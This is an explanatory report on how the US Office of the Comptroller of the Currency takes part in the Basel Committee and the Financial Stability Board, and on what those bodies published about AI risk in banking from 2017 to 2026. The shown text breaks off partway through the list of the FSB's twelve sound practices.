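# The OCC and the Work of the Basel Committee and Financial Stability Board on AI

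## How the OCC takes part in the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the US agency that charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. In September 2026 its head, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, was limiting the days examiners may spend at the banks they oversee, Sanneh reported in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (2026). In March 2024 Grovetta Gardineer, who ran the agency's bank supervision policy, told a House committee that the OCC supervised more than 1,000 institutions with over $15 trillion in assets, nearly 65 percent of all US commercial bank assets (*Statement of Grovetta N. Gardineer*, 2024).

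Some of those banks operate around the world, and two international bodies try to keep their supervision broadly consistent. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions and sets nonbinding standards for banks. It was founded in 1974, after a German bank collapsed and left many New York banks with foreign exchange losses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), founded in 2009 after the global financial crisis, coordinates national financial authorities and international standard setters across banking, insurance and securities, and reports to the G20. Both bodies have published work on artificial intelligence. The OCC has its own seat on the Basel Committee, but it joins FSB groups only when the US Treasury invites it.

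Three terms recur in what these bodies and the OCC write about AI. Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or wrongly used, as when a bank uses a credit model built on data from salaried borrowers to price loans for the self-employed. Explainability is how well people can understand how a model reached its output. A bank needs some explainability to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Third-party risk is the risk a bank takes by relying on outside suppliers. For example, a bank that rents a language model from an AI company may be unable to inspect the model or control when the supplier changes it.

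### The Basel channel

The OCC is one of four U.S. members of the Basel Committee, along with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Much of what outsiders know about their work on the committee comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), GAO auditors read nearly 600 internal agency documents on the 2011–2019 negotiation of the final Basel III standards, which govern how much capital large banks must hold to absorb losses.

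The Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision oversees the Basel Committee. It appoints the Committee's chair, gives direction and endorses finished standards. The Comptroller sits in this group personally. GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026), a second audit, on confidentiality and record-keeping, lists the other US representatives: the chair of the Federal Reserve Board, its vice chair for supervision, the president of the New York Fed and the chairman of the FDIC. The Federal Reserve System therefore fills three of the five US seats.

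The Committee itself is the next level, and each US member had one senior official on it during the Basel III talks. The Committee has four standing groups under it, for risk assessment, supervision, standard setting and outreach, and adds task forces for priority projects. Working groups of specialists do the technical work.

The Basel Committee's Financial Technology Group handles AI. Gardineer said this subgroup explores technologies such as distributed ledgers, open banking and artificial intelligence, and tries to identify trends in them. She mentioned it while describing the forums in which the OCC takes part, so the OCC is likely involved, but she did not say who attends for the agency or what positions they have taken there.

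GAO's account of the capital talks describes how proposals moved through this structure. The Committee set priorities and approved work plans. A Policy Development Group then assigned the reforms to working groups, whose members drafted proposals, argued for their own jurisdictions' interests, estimated the effect on banks' capital and read public comments. If they could not agree, they sent options to the level above, and senior officials could return a draft for more work. Decisions at every level required broad agreement, without a vote. When members could not agree, the Committee could allow "national discretion", a choice between approved alternatives. For instance, US law forbids the use of external credit ratings in bank capital rules, so the credit risk standard offers another way to calculate the same risk weights. Members never reached consensus on the treatment of government debt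 and left the existing standard unchanged.

Staff from all four US members worked in the major groups, and a US official led one of them. The US agencies also met several times a year to align their strategies and sometimes sent joint letters. This is good evidence that the OCC was active, but its separate contribution is hard to isolate because the four institutions may have agreed on a US position beforehand. GAO was also studying work on capital standards, and the Financial Technology Group may well work more loosely, because a paper that sets no capital requirement needs no study of its effect on capital.

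### The FSB channel

The FSB's members are central banks, finance ministries and securities regulators from 24 jurisdictions, along with international bodies such as the Basel Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) lists the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Treasury Department as the primary US representatives. Other US agencies take part in working groups.

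Gardineer told Congress that the OCC is not a member of the FSB, but that Treasury invites it into FSB groups "when our expertise is relevant to the topic under consideration." Her only example was a working group on cross-border payments. She also mentioned the FSB's effort to agree on a common cybersecurity vocabulary, but did not say whether OCC staff took part.

Neither Gardineer nor the Congressional Research Service says that OCC staff have taken part in an FSB group on AI, though Treasury may have invited them to one. A Basel Committee report is at least evidence that the OCC belonged to the body that issued it, but an FSB report on AI is not by itself evidence that the OCC contributed. The Basel Committee is also a member of the FSB, so a view the OCC pressed in Basel could reach the FSB indirectly, mixed with the views of the Committee's 44 other members.

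### From an international text to a US requirement

Nothing the Basel Committee or the Financial Stability Board publishes binds US banks. The Congressional Research Service explains that national regulators cannot conclude treaties, so their international agreements have no force in the US without legislation or rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the OCC makes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting and considering public comments, and issuing a final rule, for which it is legally accountable.

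A Basel standard can change when US agencies adopt it. Gardineer's example concerns derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of fuel. A bank that holds a derivative must hold capital against the risk that the other party will fail while owing it money. Under the Basel standard, the bank estimates this exposure and multiplies it by 1.4 as a margin of caution. In a 2020 rule, the US banking agencies dropped the multiplier for contracts with commercial end-users, businesses such as an airline that hedges its fuel bill. An estimated exposure of $10 million to the airline counts as $10 million in the United States and $14 million under the Basel standard. The agencies reasoned that most such contracts already carry enough protection and that the extra charge would have made hedging more expensive for ordinary companies.

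US agencies can also take a long time to implement the Committee's standards. The Committee finished the last Basel III standards in 2017 and 2019. The agencies proposed rules to implement many of them in September 2023, but GAO found that they still had not issued a final rule as of January 5, 2026.

Agencies often address new technology such as AI through supervisory guidance, which states what an agency considers sound practice. Guidance does not bind banks as a law or regulation does, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally does not require a comment period for it. An idea from a Basel or FSB paper on AI could therefore enter OCC guidance without public comment, though it would carry less legal weight than it would in a regulation.

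### What outsiders can find out

The Basel Committee expects its members to keep its discussions, and the internal papers and analyses behind them, confidential under Organizational Regulations that it adopted by consensus in 2013 and revised in 2018. Officials do not sign anything to accept these rules. There is no formal penalty for a breach, but US officials told GAO that the Committee could cut off a member's access to information or, by consensus, expel it. They knew of no breach involving US staff. They defended the rules by saying that people speak more frankly in private and that the Committee does not want the public to mistake a draft position for a decision.

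These rules limited even GAO's auditors, who saw the US agencies' own papers but no nonpublic Committee documents for the 2025 report. GAO delivered a sensitive version in December 2024. The agencies determined that the statements about their positions and negotiating moves were controlled information, so GAO left them out of the version it published in March 2025. The public report shows that US officials took part at every level and had broad shared priorities, but not what the OCC argued for on a given point. However, OCC officials said they would give Basel information to the chairs of the congressional committees with jurisdiction, if asked.

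The OCC's own records policy was a second obstacle. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve documents that show how they work and what they decide. The Federal Reserve's records policy expressly covers its work in international organizations, and the FDIC tells staff to write up and archive Committee meetings. The OCC's policy did not mention the Committee. OCC officials told GAO that Basel papers became records only if staff used them to make a rule, and that they considered this policy adequate.

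GAO disagreed for practical reasons. OCC staff had written papers on the Basel III standards in 2017 and 2019, but the agencies didn't propose their rule until 2023. If nobody decides whether a paper is a record until a rulemaking begins, the paper may be gone by then. The problem looks worse for AI. Under the OCC's reading, notes from a Financial Technology Group meeting that never fed into a rule would never have become records, so a full file on the agency's earlier AI work in Basel may not exist.

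The OCC accepted GAO's recommendation and promised guidance to staff by April 2026, but issued it in May. The web page for GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026) lists the recommendation as closed and implemented based on that guidance, which covers interagency and international committees and working groups in general. Staff who represent the OCC on these bodies must now keep documents that they share internally, that show the OCC's contributions, or that inform its work. When in doubt, they must treat a document as a record. The wording is broad enough to cover an FSB group that the OCC joins at Treasury's invitation.

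The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records, subject to nine exemptions, but few people have used it to ask about the Basel Committee. The OCC received more than 9,200 requests from 2019 through 2024, and GAO found that none concerned the Committee. OCC officials suggested that consultation with the industry might explain the low numbers. The Federal Reserve received two requests about Basel work, one on Basel III and one on the Committee's climate task force, and withheld the records it found as confidential financial information and internal deliberation. The FDIC received one, for data on the effects of the original Basel I standards, and supplied the data. Because the OCC received no Basel requests in those years, the Federal Reserve's two refusals are the closest guide to how the OCC might handle one.

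### The argument over taking part

Gardineer argued for participation mainly as a way to influence international standards. US banks had long faced a leverage ratio, which requires a minimum amount of capital relative to total assets, however safe those assets look. After the 2008 crisis, US regulators persuaded the Basel Committee to add one to the international standards, so that foreign competitors faced a similar minimum. She also argued that a common baseline stops other countries from undercutting US banks with lax rules, and that supervisors learn from one another about technologies that cross borders, including generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content. For AI, this learning is probably the stronger argument, since it can happen even if the Committee never agrees on a standard.

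At the same hearing, Michael Gibson, the Federal Reserve's director of supervision and regulation, responded to concerns about sovereignty. "Nothing that's agreed in Basel or developed there is binding," he said, according to American Banker's *Regulators highlight benefits of international regulatory accords*. Former regulators have since made a similar defense, including Randal Quarles, once the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who argued in *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators* that US interests had essentially driven the Committee since its founding.

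Critics mostly accept that the standards are nonbinding but object that the public is consulted too late. Carney (2025), in *What happens in Basel doesn’t stay there*, made this case on behalf of the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby. He wrote that by the time a US agency asks for comments, its officials have already settled the main questions in Switzerland and treat the result as final. He added that farmers, small businesses and housing groups do not follow the Basel Committee and learn of a standard only when it is nearly finished. He wanted agencies to publish an advance notice before they negotiate, consult more widely and report regularly to Congress. *US Banking Group Calls International Banking Organizations Secretive* (2017) reports that the association had asked for such notices years earlier. In January 2017 Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman, had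 gone further and demanded that the Federal Reserve stop taking part in these forums.

Others besides banks have complained about the Committee's secrecy. In 2022 the Committee changed how it calculates the extra capital that the world's most important banks must hold, which lowered the requirement for Europe's largest banks. Unusually, it did so without public comment. Better Markets criticized the secrecy in *Federal Reserve Must Explain Its Role in Basel Committee Reducing Capital* (2022), out of concern that regulators had weakened the rules for big banks. McHenry raised the same change at the 2024 hearing and argued that bank regulators should report on their talks much as US trade negotiators do.

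US participation also raises constitutional concerns about who these negotiators answer to. Bisanz and Taft, in *US Participation in the Basel Committee and the Issue of Transparency*, point out that Congress has only implicitly authorized US membership, through a 1983-era lending law written as if the agencies already belonged. Neither Treasury nor the State Department has a seat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in April 2025 that the arrangement outsources US policy with little public rationale.

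GAO's evidence is mixed. Every final Basel III standard went through at least one round of public comment, and the Committee received about 750 letters on 13 consultation papers, but only about 18 percent of the letters came from US organizations. The OCC also held more than 20 meetings with banks and industry groups about the standards, and Bisanz and Taft found no sign of them in the public file for the later US proposal. This fits Carney's complaint fairly well, although his own members were among those with access.

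The claim that Basel dictates US rules is weaker. The derivatives multiplier and the long delay over Basel III are evidence against it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the discontent may be with independent US regulators, who pursue their own priorities without asking Congress and then see them reflected in international agreements. The US proposal would have raised capital requirements for affected banks by 16 percent, compared with 10 percent for the European version and 3.2 percent for the Bank of England's. At the hearing, Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, said he did not think Americans should blame the Europeans for the difference.

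### The disclosure bills

At least six bills in the 2023–2024 Congress would have required more disclosure, but none became law. Two newer bills would apply to the OCC by name.

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency in Banking Act* (2025), which Senator John Kennedy introduced on March 11, 2025, would require the four US members of the Basel Committee to publish a joint report by January 31 each year. The report would cover who will attend the meetings, which problems and options they expect to discuss, and what every subcommittee is doing. If their plans changed significantly, the members would have to inform Congress within 30 days and provide a summary of the minutes and the position of each US representative. The subcommittee requirement matters most for AI because it would make the Financial Technology Group's agenda public. The bill does not cover the FSB. The unofficial tracker congress.wiki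 lists no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced. It also describes the usual objection that negotiators who must publish their positions may bargain less freely and speak less candidly.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *American FIRST Act of 2025* (2025), which Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced that December, is broader. It would require the Comptroller to report annually to Congress on the agency's dealings with international forums, including the Basel Committee and the FSB. The report would cover the positions OCC representatives took and why, summaries of their meetings, and any changes to rules, guidance or supervisory practice that the Comptroller expected to result. Because guidance is included, the report would cover AI documents that never lead to a rule. As introduced, however, the bill requires these details only for forums in which the Comptroller "maintained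 membership", and the OCC is not a member of the FSB. Read literally, the bill would require the Comptroller to describe the OCC's work there at Treasury's invitation only in general terms.

This House bill has advanced further than Kennedy's. The committee reported it to the full House on February 25, 2026, according to the Congressional Record index in govinfo's *Committee on Financial Services (House)*. By then Representative French Hill had also put its provisions into a larger banking package, where they appear as section 404 in the contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026). The House passed the package by 270 votes to 155 on July 21, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026). But House Rules Committee's *H.R. 6955* (2026) shows that the House voted on a modified text, so the January contents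 list does not establish whether the passed version includes section 404. The package needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, as Williams noted in *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate* (2026). Bills lapse if Congress does not enact them before its term ends in January 2027.

### Leaving a forum

The OCC can also withdraw from international bodies. In March 2024 testimony, Gardineer listed the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) among the agency's international forums. Central banks and supervisors use the network to share practices on climate risk, and the OCC had been a member since 2021. This membership drew particular criticism in Congress. The Congressional Research Service observed that US financial law does not mention environmental policy, and that regulators had relied on their general mandate to keep the financial system stable.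 In February 2025, a few weeks after a change of administration, the OCC left the network without needing an act of Congress. It stayed on the Basel Committee, and in January 2026 GAO still listed it as one of the four US members.

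## What the Basel Committee has published on AI and machine learning

The Basel Committee has worked on AI since at least 2021, with the OCC as a member throughout. It has published a short newsletter on AI, a report on digital finance that covers AI at some length, and a set of principles on outside suppliers that apply to AI but don't mention it. It has not issued a standard on AI, and its 2025–26 work programme includes no plan for one.

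### The 2021 work programme and the 2022 newsletter

The Committee made AI a priority in its work programme for 2021–22, which Finextra's *AI in regulation to be strategic priority for Basel Committee* reproduces. The Committee listed "the role of artificial intelligence / machine learning in banking and supervision" under better supervision, one of the programme's three themes. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. The Committee therefore planned to look at supervisors' own tools as well as banks' models. A work programme places no duties on banks. The Committee also declared the Basel III policy agenda finished in the programme, so it took up AI as a matter of supervisory practice at a time when it had little interest in new rules.

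The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published on March 16, 2022, summarizes Committee members' discussions up to that point. The newsletter is for information only and "does not constitute new supervisory guidance or expectations." It identifies three areas for further work: explainability, governance, and resilience and financial stability.

On explainability, the Committee said that AI models can be more complex than traditional ones and therefore harder to manage. It observed that banks generally seek as much insight into a model as the risk of the activity warrants, and it did not ask for full transparency. A bank would therefore want to know more about a model that approves mortgages than about one that sorts customer emails. If an outside company builds the model, the bank remains responsible for checking and overseeing it.

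Governance covers who is accountable for model-driven decisions. AI models often use large, varied datasets, which makes it harder for a bank to ensure that the data are accurate, relevant, secure and confidential. Models can also reproduce biases and errors in their training data. Banks and supervisors were therefore checking whether existing roles and responsibilities were still sufficient. The Committee added that banks need skilled people to build, validate, use and audit these models.

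The Committee gave less reasoning on resilience and financial stability. For individual banks, it pointed to cyber risk, because large data sets, links to suppliers and cloud services give attackers more ways in. It also asked what wider use of AI would mean for the financial system as a whole, but offered no argument.

The Basel Committee (2022) reported that its members discussed AI again at their meeting of September 14–15, 2022. They covered the difficulty of explaining model outputs, banks' governance and accountability, and AI applications from third parties. They agreed to keep assessing developments and to exchange good supervisory practices. The published account is one paragraph long, and the rest of the discussion is confidential under the Committee's rules.

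### The chair's warning about banking crises

In *Managing AI in banking*, an April 2024 speech in Washington, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, argued that AI models "could potentially amplify future banking crises" if left unchecked. Nobody had yet seen how the models perform over a full financial cycle, from easy credit through bust to recovery.

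He reasoned that the models rely heavily on historical patterns and miss how people behave under stress, according to Central Banking's *Banks’ AI models are flawed*. He called the risk of misspecification, meaning that a model leaves out or misstates something important, "incredibly high". For example, several banks might train credit models on a decade of rising house prices. The models rate mortgages as safe, the banks lend more, and prices rise further, which seems to prove the models right. When prices fall, the models downgrade the same borrowers at once and the banks cut lending together, pushing prices down further.

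Hernández de Cos thought that supervisors could manage these problems if they adapted and cooperated. According to Huw Jones of Reuters, he also urged banks to make AI risks part of their daily risk management and called for central banks and regulators to agree on a suitable regulatory baseline. He was giving his own views, not the Committee's. Scientific advisers to the ESRB (2025), the European Union's systemic risk board, later made a similar point, that AI struggles with rare, extreme events because it relies on past data. This is plausible but remains a prediction, since the lack of a full cycle that worried Hernández de Cos also means there is little evidence to test it.

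### *Digitalisation of finance*

The Basel Committee published its fullest treatment of AI a month later in *Digitalisation of finance* (2024), which also covers cloud computing, data-sharing software and distributed ledgers. The report describes what banks and supervisors were doing, based partly on a survey of Committee members and supervisors in other countries. The Committee stated that the report's conclusions "do not constitute formal standards or guidance" and that its case studies were not endorsements.

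Banks were using AI to assess borrowers, trade, detect fraud and money laundering, and run chatbots, but most were cautious. In higher-risk work, they often used AI only to check another model or to inform a human decision. Some said they were holding back partly because they did not know what regulators expected. Banks made limited use of generative AI, and some were testing it internally to save staff time. The survey dates from early 2024, so it is a poor guide to how banks use AI now.

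In a case study from Italy, some lenders used machine learning to score households and businesses that applied for credit. A human analyst made the final decision, though some lenders planned to remove that step for fast loans after a test period. Only half had fairness standards, which consisted of deleting sensitive variables such as gender and age from the data. The Committee noted that this ignores indirect effects. For example, an applicant's occupation may indicate her gender even after gender is deleted. In two cases the models were also used to calculate risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, so Basel capital standards already apply to some uses of AI.

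The Committee explained several ways AI can increase model risk. A model may fit its training data so closely that it fails in new conditions. If a model updates itself, the bank may not be able to see what changed. Generative AI can produce false statements and give different answers to the same question over time, and the tools banks use to explain simpler models may not work on it. Banks may also depend on outside developers because they lack the skills to build such models.

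The Committee also raised some of the chair's concerns about the wider system. It wrote that AI trading could amplify swings in market prices and that errors in a widely used model could affect many banks at once. The danger is greater if the same companies supply both the models and the banks' cloud services.

The Committee listed controls it had seen banks use for generative AI. Some banks allowed only low-risk uses or blocked public chatbots. Others had staff review the outputs, or limited a model to a vetted library of documents and checked that the sources it cited existed. The Committee did not require these controls, and it cautioned that many of the ways banks manage digital risks had not been tested in a downturn.

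The report ends with eight implications for banks and supervisors. The most relevant to AI is that human judgment still matters: "Automation cannot remove responsibility or accountability for decision-making." A bank's senior managers and board remain responsible, and having a person review what a model produces, known as keeping a "human in the loop", can reduce risk. The Committee left open the possibility of new standards or guidance if needed.

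### The 2025 principles on outside suppliers

The Basel Committee's closest thing to guidance on AI is its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk*, published on December 10, 2025. The 12 principles address large internationally active banks and their supervisors, and for banks they replace a 2005 paper on outsourcing. When the Committee released a draft in July 2024, it explained that the principles were technology-neutral and could apply to AI even though they did not mention it. The Committee's notice appears in Finextra's *Basel Committee opens call for comments on management of third party risks*.

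A bank might buy fraud screening from a software company. The software relies on an AI developer's language model, which runs in a cloud company's data centers. The bank has a contract only with the software company. The Committee calls the developer and the cloud company "nth parties", meaning suppliers further down the chain. It considers the screening service critical, and expects stricter controls, if its failure could significantly impair the bank's critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations.

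Before signing, the bank should assess the risks of the arrangement and investigate the software company, including how well it manages its own suppliers. The contract should set out each side's rights and duties. For a critical service, the software company should pass equivalent obligations down to its essential suppliers, and the bank should have a right to information, including notice of incidents. The bank should then monitor the service, plan for disruption and prepare an exit plan in case the arrangement ends suddenly. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BCBS principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) also highlights the need for banks to keep a register of their suppliers and map the supply chains behind them.

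That map can help a bank see concentration risk, the danger of depending on too few suppliers. A bank might buy its fraud screening, chatbot and coding assistant from three vendors and find that all three rely on the same AI developer. The Committee counts this as concentration if a failure could affect the bank's critical operations. Each bank must manage its own concentration, while supervisors watch for suppliers that much of the banking system depends on.

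These principles have more weight than the newsletter because the Committee offers them as guidance and a "common baseline". Like the Committee's other texts, they do not bind US banks. They may also be hard to apply to a dominant supplier, as the Committee noted in 2024 that banks can struggle to enforce audit rights over cloud companies. FSI's *Sound management of third-party risk* (2026) lists all 12 principles, and none deals specifically with testing a model's answers or explaining them.

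### Work in 2025 and 2026

The Basel Committee's overseers endorsed its 2025–26 *Work programme* in February 2025. The programme includes AI only as part of the Committee's "horizon scanning" of digital developments. This looks like a step down from 2021, when AI was a named focus of supervisory work. The programme's two concrete supervisory projects on digital finance were the third-party principles and work on information and communication technology (ICT), and the Committee has since published documents on both.

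The Basel Committee (2025) reported that its members met in Mexico City in November 2025, discussed how banks were using AI, and agreed to continue monitoring it. By May 2026 their attention had turned to cyber attacks. The Basel Committee (2026) said that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, could help banks find and fix weaknesses, but that malicious use "may materially change the speed and scale of cyber incidents." Members agreed to keep monitoring developments and to share what they learned.

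The Basel Committee's (2026) ICT report, published on June 2, does little to address that concern. It describes how banks handle non-malicious incidents, such as a faulty software update, and leaves out deliberate attacks. The Committee's companion report on cyber resilience dates from 2018, well before today's AI models. In the June announcement, the Committee promised only to continue monitoring AI's implications for banks' cyber security.

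The Committee met again in Indonesia on September 28–29, 2026. Alves (2026) reported in *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* that the Committee was increasing its vigilance over AI and had approved several measures that would shape its work in the coming months. The Basel Committee (2026) issued policy documents on October 16, but they concerned the world's most important banks, not AI.

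Other papers from Basel are easy to mistake for the Committee's own. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, also runs the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), whose staff wrote a survey of AI rules, *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024). The survey states that the views in it do not necessarily reflect those of the Basel-based committees. Hernández de Cos now heads the BIS (*Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, 2026), so his more recent speeches do not come from the Committee's chair. Erik Thedéen, governor of Sweden's central bank, now chairs the Committee.

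### Are general principles enough?

So far, the Committee has published only shared analysis and general risk management principles. The best argument for this approach is that AI changes faster than the Committee can write standards. The 2022 newsletter does not mention generative AI, which the 2024 report discusses separately, and by 2026 members were worried about AI-assisted cyber attacks. A detailed standard written in 2022 would probably have missed both developments.

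AI also creates many risks that banks already have to manage. The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, said in a February 2026 speech that banks must pair new technology with strong governance, sound risk management and compliance with existing rules. In the Committee's 2024 survey, most supervisors considered their existing approaches to AI suitable for generative AI too.

The Committee asks banks to understand their models in proportion to the risk, but the technology can make this hard. The economist Jon Danielsson (2025) judged in *AI and financial stability* that the explainability of frontier models was improving but still insufficient for many regulatory requirements. The Committee has not settled what a bank should do if a model performs well but nobody can fully explain it. The bank could refuse to use the model, limit it to minor tasks or rely on testing, and supervisors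 in different countries may accept different answers.

Human review is also less reassuring than it seemed in 2024. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had questioned the value of human review and suggested that overall accountability matters more. Their view weakens the case for one of the Committee's main safeguards but supports its insistence that managers and boards remain responsible.

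The gap looks widest for risks that no single bank can control. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* warns that the use of similar models across firms, excessive trust in AI and the speed of automated decisions could cause instability. It proposes changes to bank regulation and supervision, alongside competition and consumer protection policies. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) makes the stronger claim that frontier AI has turned cyber risk from a problem for individual banks into one that can hit many at once. If so, good risk management at each bank will not be enough. The third-party principles ask supervisors to look for shared dependencies, but in 2024 the Committee found that most supervisors had no direct power over the technology companies involved.

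Other authorities have written guidance specifically for AI. Singapore issued guidelines for financial institutions in October 2026, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). The Financial Stability Board has also gone further than the Basel Committee. In November, Hodge (2026) reported in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* that the Board had set out 12 "sound practices" for firms that adopt AI.

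## The Financial Stability Board's AI reports from 2017 to 2026

The FSB published its first report on AI in November 2017, more than four years before the Basel Committee's newsletter. Its reports also have a wider audience, because they cover insurers, fund managers, trading firms and payment companies as well as banks. Like the Basel Committee's papers, they are not binding.

### The 2017 assessment

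In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), the FSB found firms already using AI to assess borrowers, automate conversations with customers, manage their capital, check their risk models, trade and run investment portfolios. Firms also used it to comply with regulation, and supervisors used it to oversee firms.

Two of the FSB's warnings recur in its later work. The first was that firms might come to depend on a few technology suppliers, some of them outside financial regulators' authority. The second was that if firms could not interpret or audit their models, nobody might be able to work out after a market shock why the models had behaved as they did. The FSB concluded that firms should test their tools properly and train them on unbiased data. It did not call for new rules, but said authorities should keep monitoring the technology, whose use they could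 barely measure.

### What had changed by 2024

The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) updated the assessment that November. The FSB drew on its members' experience, published research and meetings with outsiders, including a roundtable with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Although the technology had changed a great deal since 2017, the FSB thought that firms' reasons for wanting AI, such as profit and competition, had hardly changed.

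One advance was the transformer, a neural network design that relates each word in a text to the words around it, so it can distinguish the bark of a dog from the bark of a tree. Transformers made large language models possible, and these models let people give computers instructions in ordinary language instead of code. Better chips also let firms process more data at lower cost.

Firms had also grown more willing to rent computing power from cloud companies, even for critical work, and they could buy pre-trained models. A small lender no longer needed its own data center or research team, but it depended on its suppliers to keep their services running.

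The FSB cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that the financial sector's investment in AI could rise from $166 billion in 2023 to $400 billion by 2027. Most uses still served internal operations or regulatory compliance, and few brought in new kinds of revenue. Many firms were cautious about generative AI, but the FSB warned that this could change quickly because the technology was easy to use. The FSB also admitted it lacked comprehensive data on adoption.

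### How trouble could spread

The FSB named four main ways in which AI could make the financial system more fragile.

- **Supplier concentration.** Firms rely on specialized chips, cloud services and pre-trained models, and few companies sell them. When one payment company fails for its own reasons, its customers can usually turn to a rival. If both companies run on the same cloud service and that service fails, the customers may have nowhere to go.
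- **Market correlation.** Firms that use the same models and data may trade, lend and set prices in the same way at the same time, which makes market stress worse.
- **Cyber attacks.** Criminals can use AI to attack more often and do more damage. A firm's own AI also gives them more ways in, through its data, its suppliers and the new ways people interact with its systems. An attacker who breaks into one supplier might reach many of its clients, and customers of banks that escaped might still panic and withdraw their money.
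- **Model risk, data quality and governance.** Firms may not understand a complex model or know what data its developer trained it on. A flaw in one bank's own model hurts that bank. The same flaw in a model that many banks rent could lead all of them to underestimate the same risk.

Market correlation is the least intuitive of these dangers, because it can arise even when every firm has been careful. Suppose a dozen investment funds use the same language model to analyze company news and trade corporate bonds. The model wrongly classifies an announcement as a sign that a large company will default. All twelve funds sell the company's bonds within seconds, since no person has to approve the trades. Few buyers are ready, so the price drops much further than the news justifies.

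Other funds have borrowed money against the same bonds, and their lenders now demand more collateral. To raise cash, these funds sell whatever they can, including government bonds, and those prices fall too. The losses then reach pension funds and banks that never used the model. Each of the twelve funds may have tested the model and found it accurate on average, but their tests could not show how many competitors would act on the same mistake.

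This chain can happen only if firms share a model or data and let the AI act with little delay. In 2024, most firms used AI for internal work, so the chain was more a future possibility than a description of the market. The FSB also pointed to dangers outside its main four, including AI-assisted fraud, disinformation in financial markets, and AI systems that harm stability because nobody has set them up to stay within legal and ethical limits.

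The FSB found that existing financial rules already address many of these vulnerabilities, but thought more work might be needed. It suggested that national authorities and international standard setters "may wish to" fill gaps in their data, check whether their rules were adequate, and improve their ability to supervise AI, for instance by sharing information across borders. This left each authority to decide whether its own rules fell short.

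### The 2025 report on monitoring

The FSB next turned to the data problem in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. Andrew Bailey, the chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, presented the report to the G20 in October 2025 in his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2025). He also announced that the FSB would shift its attention from developing policy to monitoring risks and helping countries carry out reforms they had already agreed to.

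The blogger elmerdata, in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, calls the monitoring report less glamorous than its predecessor but more consequential, because the FSB tried to specify what supervisors should measure. The FSB proposed direct and proxy indicators of AI adoption. A direct indicator might be the share of surveyed banks that say they use AI to approve loans. A proxy might be the number of AI specialists banks are trying to hire, which is easier to count but gives only a rough idea of what the specialists will do.

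Other indicators concern suppliers. Authorities would look at how critical an AI service is to a firm and how easily the firm could replace it. A tool that summarizes meetings may be hard to replace but not critical, because its failure would do little harm. A fraud filter may be critical because a bank may be unable to process payments for long without it. Authorities would also track how many firms rely on the same widely used models.

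The FSB found that authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage. One obstacle is that they define AI differently. If one country's survey counts fraud-detection software from the 1990s and another's counts only chatbots, nobody can combine the results or use them to tell which country's banks are more exposed.

The report's case study covers a harder problem, the AI supply chain. The 2024 report already had an annex on the supply chain for large language models. A supervisor who asks only banks about their suppliers could count dozens of companies and miss the two or three model developers and cloud companies behind them.

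### Who led the work on sound practices

The FSB's Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation oversaw its 2026 project on how firms should adopt AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chaired the committee. Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led its workstream on AI. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists AI among the subjects of reports that the FSB delivered at the request of the US presidency of the G20.

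Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on a July speech in which Bowman discussed lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI and said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasize innovation in banking. The FSB's practices are also less demanding where the risk is lower. That view is common among regulators, so the resemblance is weak evidence of her personal influence.

These documents do not show what part, if any, the OCC played. Neither the 2024 report nor the June 2026 consultation report includes a list of contributors.

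### The 12 practices

The FSB published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a draft for comment on June 10, 2026. The FSB judged that AI adoption had accelerated since its 2024 report. Banks were adopting it quickly in areas such as fraud detection and document processing, but remained more careful about core financial decisions. The FSB also recognized that avoiding AI has risks, since a bank without it may struggle to catch fraud.

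Practices 1 to 4 concern the whole organization. The board and senior managers should decide how AI fits the firm's strategy and how much risk to accept (practice 1). The firm should make clear who is accountable (2), include AI in its risk management and document how it uses AI (3), and keep its skills and policies up to date as AI changes (4).

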